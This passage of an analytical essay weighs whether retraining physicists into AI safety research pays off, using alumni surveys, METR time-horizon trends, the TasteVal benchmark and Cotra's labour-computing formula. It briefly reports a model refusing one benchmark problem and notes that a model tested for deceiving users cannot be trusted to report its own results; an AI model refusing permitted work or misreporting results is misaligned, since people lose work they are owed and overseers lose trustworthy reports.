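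Defenders reply that safety research gains far more from each new person because the field is so much smaller. A standard illustration starts with 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and pessimistically assumes that a programme sends 500 people to each side. The ratio of capabilities to safety researchers then falls from 10:1 to 7:1. Critics can answer that the ratio doesn't matter if the extra 500 capabilities researchers bring dangerous systems forward. But if such systems were ten years away and 5 per cent more capabilities staff made them arrive six months sooner, safety research would still get 14,250 years of work (1,500 people for nine and a half years) instead of 10,000. The critics' answer succeeds only if some safety research can't go faster with more people, or if the alumni who join capabilities teams are far more productive than the average researcher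 there. The second is quite possible at a company that trains frontier models. Even so, with eight alumni in safety for each one in capabilities, the programme does net harm only if that one person does more harm than the other eight do good.

A harder objection is that some work labelled as safety makes today's models more reliable, and so more profitable, but may do nothing to control much more powerful ones. If a large part of the 80 per cent do work of that kind, counting job titles misses most of the harm. No alumni survey can settle this, because the answer depends on which research will prove useful later. People also disagree about those who openly join capabilities teams. Their training might make them more willing to raise concerns or to move to safety later, or it might just give their employers useful ideas.

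Some critics blame the early effort to interest talented people in the risks of AI for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Anyone who counts those companies as a harm should also count the field of AI safety as a benefit, since much of it grew from the same effort. Weighing the two requires guessing what would have happened without either, and is little help in deciding whether to fund another fellowship in 2027.

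Company fellowships may lead more directly to capabilities work. According to USC Viterbi, Anthropic's January programme includes tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine-learning systems, as well as safety and security. Anthropic says the fellows it counts as having joined went to work on safety, but a physicist in one of the other tracks may learn skills for making models faster or more capable.

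For physicists, it also matters where they would have gone otherwise. Take 100 machine-learning students, 60 of whom would have joined capabilities teams. If a fellowship leaves only 10 of them there, it has taken 50 people away from capabilities research. Of 100 physicists, perhaps 5 would have ended up in capabilities without any help, and the rest would have stayed in physics or gone into finance. If 10 do so after the fellowship, it has added 5. The two programmes would report the same 10 per cent, so a low rate is less reassuring for a programme that recruits outside machine learning. (The numbers are invented, and as AI companies hire more scientists directly, the gap between the two groups will shrink.)

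### Results by earlier field

None of the published results separate physicists from anyone else. Anthropic names physics first among the backgrounds of its successful fellows but gives no numbers. In the 2024 MATS survey, 20 per cent of respondents had a doctorate, but the survey does not record the subject. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* sorts applicants by degree level and by whether they were still studying. According to its summary, the share with doctorates has shrunk, but its table shows the share rising from 20 to 28 per cent over four cohorts, then dropping to 8 per cent in the fifth. About a quarter of applicants in the fifth cohort appear to have no degree level recorded, so the drop probably reflects a change in the application form.

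The surveys therefore support part of the fourth premise of the case for retraining, namely that most participants work on safety afterwards. It is not known how many would have done so without the programmes, or what share of the participating physicists went on to safety work.

MATS could fill the second gap quickly. It apparently holds applications, mentors' ratings and publication records for the same people, so it would need to add only the subject of each person's last degree. If a tenth of its 500 or so alumni came from physics, it could compare those 50 with the other 450. A difference in placement rates of more than about 12 percentage points would be unlikely to be due to chance, so the comparison could show whether physicists do much better or much worse than everyone else.

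## How AI that does research changes the case for retraining

A physicist who starts retraining in December 2026 and needs 14 or 15 months, including the wait for a place, will be looking for a job in February or March 2028. The fifth premise of the case for retraining is that safety teams will still have work for her then.

### Research that AI already does

Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's code contributions in September, according to Infobae's report on the company's October securities filing. Code is only one part of research, but Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26 per cent of all research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised this work, and Anthropic's own models rated how much of it Claude led. The share can't keep growing at that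 rate, but fewer than two more doublings would bring it to 100 per cent.

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI hopes to have an automated researcher by March 2028, when the physicist would be ready. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports the company's estimate that agents already do three days' work for every day its human researchers do.

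OpenAI's November figures vary more by task. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents finish 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help, but fail three quarters of the complex coding tasks involved in running finished models efficiently.

The nonprofit METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal evidence this autumn. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

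Most of this is capabilities research, but safety teams run the same kinds of experiments with the same agents. Claude has already outscored 28 safety researchers at devising fixes for faulty behaviour.

### Time horizons

METR measures AI agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the method, which is to time skilled people on a set of tasks and then give AI agents the same tasks. An agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which it should succeed half the time. METR finds it by fitting a curve of this form to the agent's results:

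p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. An agent with a horizon of 27 hours and a b of 1 (a round number for illustration) would succeed four times in five on tasks of just under seven hours, and nine times in ten on tasks of three hours. An agent with a long horizon can therefore still fail a good many short tasks.

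*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons would grow tenfold during a year of retraining, to 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Over the physicist's 15 months, they would grow 18-fold, to about 485 hours, or twelve weeks of full-time work, which is the length of a MATS fellowship. If the trend holds, by the time she has learned to do a fellowship project, an AI agent will be able to do a project of that length about half the time, provided that its success is easy to check.

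The doubling time is the more reliable of the two figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 per cent. If the same is true of the November figure, horizons would grow by a factor of 8 to 13 in a year. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but at the current pace an error of that size would shift the forecast by only about four months.

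Whether the tasks resemble real research matters more. OpenAI's 46 per cent success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a horizon of roughly three hours, a ninth of METR's 27. If both horizons grew at METR's rate, agents' performance on OpenAI's real work would lag their performance on METR's tests by a little under a year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that, for tasks agents complete four times in five, METR's trend implies lengths 33 times those OpenAI reports from its own work and 41 times those Google reports. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's rate. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, in which case the lag will grow too. On these figures, the physicist has roughly a year more than the METR trend alone suggests, and perhaps much more.

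### What employers expected

MATS Research reports that the organisations it interviewed in late 2025 expected to need fewer junior people for technical work within two to five years, and more people with the research taste and strategic judgement to direct AI systems and check their output. The companies still wanted Iterators, but MATS wrote in a follow-up comment that they admitted AI would largely replace those skills in a few years. They were starting to look for Iterators who had exceptional taste or could also do some of a Connector's work.

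The interviewees based this partly on what they had seen in their own teams. Experienced engineers notice when an agent has designed its code badly and tell it what to change. Junior engineers often accept whatever the agent writes, and somebody has to rewrite it later. The tools had therefore raised the standard for newcomers.

The earliest date in that forecast is late 2027, a few months before the physicist would be ready. The interviewees made their guesses a year ago, when Claude led less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research, so the early end of their range now looks more likely than the late end.

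### Whether AI has research taste

Retraining is a poor bet if employers will mainly want people for their research taste and AI is about to have better taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests one part of taste, the ability to design experiments and interpret their results. It uses eight new problems of the kind frontier companies work on, such as choosing training data for a language model or making a model resist hostile prompts. The person or model being tested decides which experiments to run. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, writes all the code, runs it on a single processor and reports the results. Each attempt gets 40 hours of processor time.

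Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. At least two tried each problem, and the best human attempt became the standard. They then compared how much computing a model and the expert needed to reach the same score. Claude Opus 5.5 came out 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it would typically match the expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. It did so at about a thirtieth of the cost. (Opus refused one of the problems, so its figure comes from the other seven.)

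The best models' efficiency in reaching an expert's result has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate that gives a 16-fold improvement over a year. Their ability to go beyond that result is improving much more slowly. The quality of their final results, compared with the expert's, has doubled only every 14.6 months, which is less than a twofold improvement over a year, and shows no sign of speeding up.

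TasteVal supplies the problems, so it doesn't measure whether a model can choose one worth solving. It also provides a clear score, which safety research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of Opus 5.0, an older model, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the expert's. With so few problems, the drop could be due to chance, and the expert always had a score to work with. The experts also weren't allowed AI help in designing experiments, so the test doesn't make the comparison an employer would care about, between a model working alone and a person using one.

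None of the models' 540 classified solutions contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human solutions did either, so this doesn't prove that AI can't have original ideas. Most people and most of the stronger models combined known methods.

In the best human attempts, people first measured how much results varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run with a different seed. This should encourage physicists, because anyone checking an AI agent's results needs the habit of measuring that variation, and experimental physicists already have it.

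Other tests come closer to measuring how well models choose problems. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten points, so it may have done little better than guessing. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) had models write proposals from the literature as it stood in 2025, and compared them with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. Neither test has a perfect standard, since both experienced researchers' preferences and a field's published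 work can reflect bad ideas.

METR tried a more practical task, asking models to design new evaluations of AI systems, which is ordinary work for a safety researcher. Its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The likely reason, according to the same article, is that companies train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, and no program can check whether an evaluation was worth designing. This weakness could therefore last longer than others, although that would be less likely if companies found a way to train models on such tasks.

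### What a year's delay costs

Suppose a retrained scientist is useful from when she finishes retraining until AI can do her job more cheaply. She thinks AI is equally likely to reach that point one, two, four or ten years from now. Retraining takes her 15 months. The table shows how many months of useful work she can expect if she starts now and if she starts a year later.

| AI takes over her job in | Useful months, starting now | Useful months, starting in a year |
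|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0 | 0 |
| 2 years | 9 | 0 |
| 4 years | 33 | 21 |
| 10 years | 105 | 93 |
| Average | 36.75 | 28.5 |

The delay costs her about eight months on average, or 22 per cent of her useful time. In the two-year case it costs her all of it. But more than 70 per cent of her expected useful time comes from the ten-year case, so in deciding to retrain she is mostly betting that AI progress will slow down. That changes if safety work is worth more when dangerous systems are close. Her nine months in the two-year case would outweigh the 105 if each were worth twelve of the others, which isn't absurd if those nine months come just before companies build such systems. (The chances are invented. Someone who takes METR's trend at face value would give the ten-year case much less than a quarter.)

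People draw three different conclusions from all this.

### Retrain people faster

If time is short and AI tools help people learn, programmes should train more scientists in less time. Neel Nanda's experience supports this, since he credits language models with much of his fellows' faster progress. In the two-year case above, cutting the physicist's 15 months to 10 would raise her useful time from 9 months to 14.

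However, most of the time she could save has little to do with AI. Full-time study takes only 5 to 10 of the 62 to 67 weeks in her timeline, so agents that halved it would save her at most five weeks. The wait between the MATS deadline and the first day takes 19 weeks, so a programme that admitted people all year round could save more time than any coding agent.

Fast retraining also risks teaching the wrong skill. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the engineers who let AI write their code learned the least about it. A course that used this method to get physicists running experiments in a month would teach them the skill employers expect to stop paying for, rather than the one employers expect to need.

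AI's progress is also sending more scientists towards the field. The theorist who left Princeton for the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says his move began with fear of AI. In 2023 he could see arguments that AI would rival Einstein in three years or in thirty, but none that left him a full career as a physicist. He writes that thousands of academics, especially mathematicians, felt a similar shock this summer, and he urges them to apply to ARC and similar organisations. He is recruiting, so the number is presumably rhetorical. But if even a few hundred apply, they will add to the competition for junior posts just as those posts become scarcer.

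### Retrain only people who can direct AI

The employers' expectations are a reason to retrain only scientists who have already led research. The Anthropic Residency, which has places for professors and founders, follows this reasoning.

The argument is strongest when one looks at where the time goes. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 30 of them writing and running experiments and 10 deciding what to run and checking the results. If agents take over the 30 hours, she can decide on and check four times as many experiments, and she can't do more than that however fast the agents become. In general, if agents take over a share s of the work, the most she can speed up is

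1 / (1 − s)

With s at 0.75, the limit is 4. To get past it, the team needs either AI it can trust to decide and check, or more people who can do that work. Safety teams have a special reason to prefer people, because a team testing whether a model deceives its users can't simply rely on that model's report of the results.

But the evidence that senior people use agents better comes from software engineers working with code. A physicist who has led a laboratory for ten years but never seen a training run might accept a bad one as readily as a junior researcher would. She needs retraining as much as anyone, though she may benefit more from it.

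A field that trains only senior people also stops producing new ones. Under the supervision model's assumptions, a junior needs three years to become a supervisor. Three years is ten doublings at METR's rate, which would take the time horizon from 27 hours to nearly 14 working years. If that happens, the new supervisors will have little to do, but if the trend breaks well before then, the field will badly need them. A funder who is unsure which to expect should keep some junior places and fill them with people chosen more for their judgement than for their speed.

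### Spend the money on computing

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, comes nearest to arguing that people matter less than AI labour. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its study of Anthropic. She begins with the finding that Anthropic's models are improving twice as fast. Models improve through better algorithms and through larger training runs, so if the runs haven't grown faster, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress goes as

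√(labour × computing)

With the same computing power, making progress three times as fast requires nine times the labour. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at the higher speed, so Cotra estimates that it would take about ten times the labour, though she is very uncertain. She thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research this much, however many people it hired.

Her formula can also guide a safety team's budget. If ten researchers cost $200,000 each a year and share $500,000 of computing, adding a tenth more of either raises output by about 5 per cent, but the extra researcher costs $200,000 and the extra computing only $50,000. The team should therefore buy computing until it spends as much on computing as on people. Anthropic nearly does this for its safety fellows, spending about $65,000 on pay and $60,000 on computing for each. Many nonprofits are presumably far from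 that balance. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers spend $23,000 a day on coding agents, more than a MATS fellow's maximum computing budget for a month.

Extra computing also has limits. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 think much longer between experiments, total costs rose 53 per cent and efficiency rose an estimated 38 per cent, though there may have been no real gain. On their trend, waiting six weeks for a better model would improve efficiency by about as much. Spending on longer thinking therefore soon loses its value if next year's model can do the same thinking for less.

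### Whether AI multiplies people or replaces them

Cotra's tenfold gain could make a new hire add more to output or less, depending on how it comes about. If AI multiplies each person's labour, so that ten researchers do the work of 100, an eleventh adds as much labour as ten people used to. By her formula, that raises output by about three times as much as a new hire did before AI. If agents instead work independently and do the work of 90 people in addition to the original ten, an eleventh researcher adds only one person's labour to the equivalent of 100, and raises output by about a third as much as a new hire did before AI.

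Cotra imagines the first case, as if each researcher lived ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's figures fit this case for now, since people still lead about three quarters of the research there. But the second case is approaching quickly. The share of research led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, less than half the time it takes to retrain a physicist.

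Both cases can exist in the same team. Agents already compete with researchers who can only run experiments that others choose, and may outcompete them by 2028. Researchers who can choose experiments and catch false results get more done as agents improve, until agents can do those things too. The fifth premise is therefore weak for physicists who retrain as junior experimenters, but reasonable for those who can run a project alone by early 2028. The physicist in the timeline reaches that stage only at the end of her extension, if all goes well.
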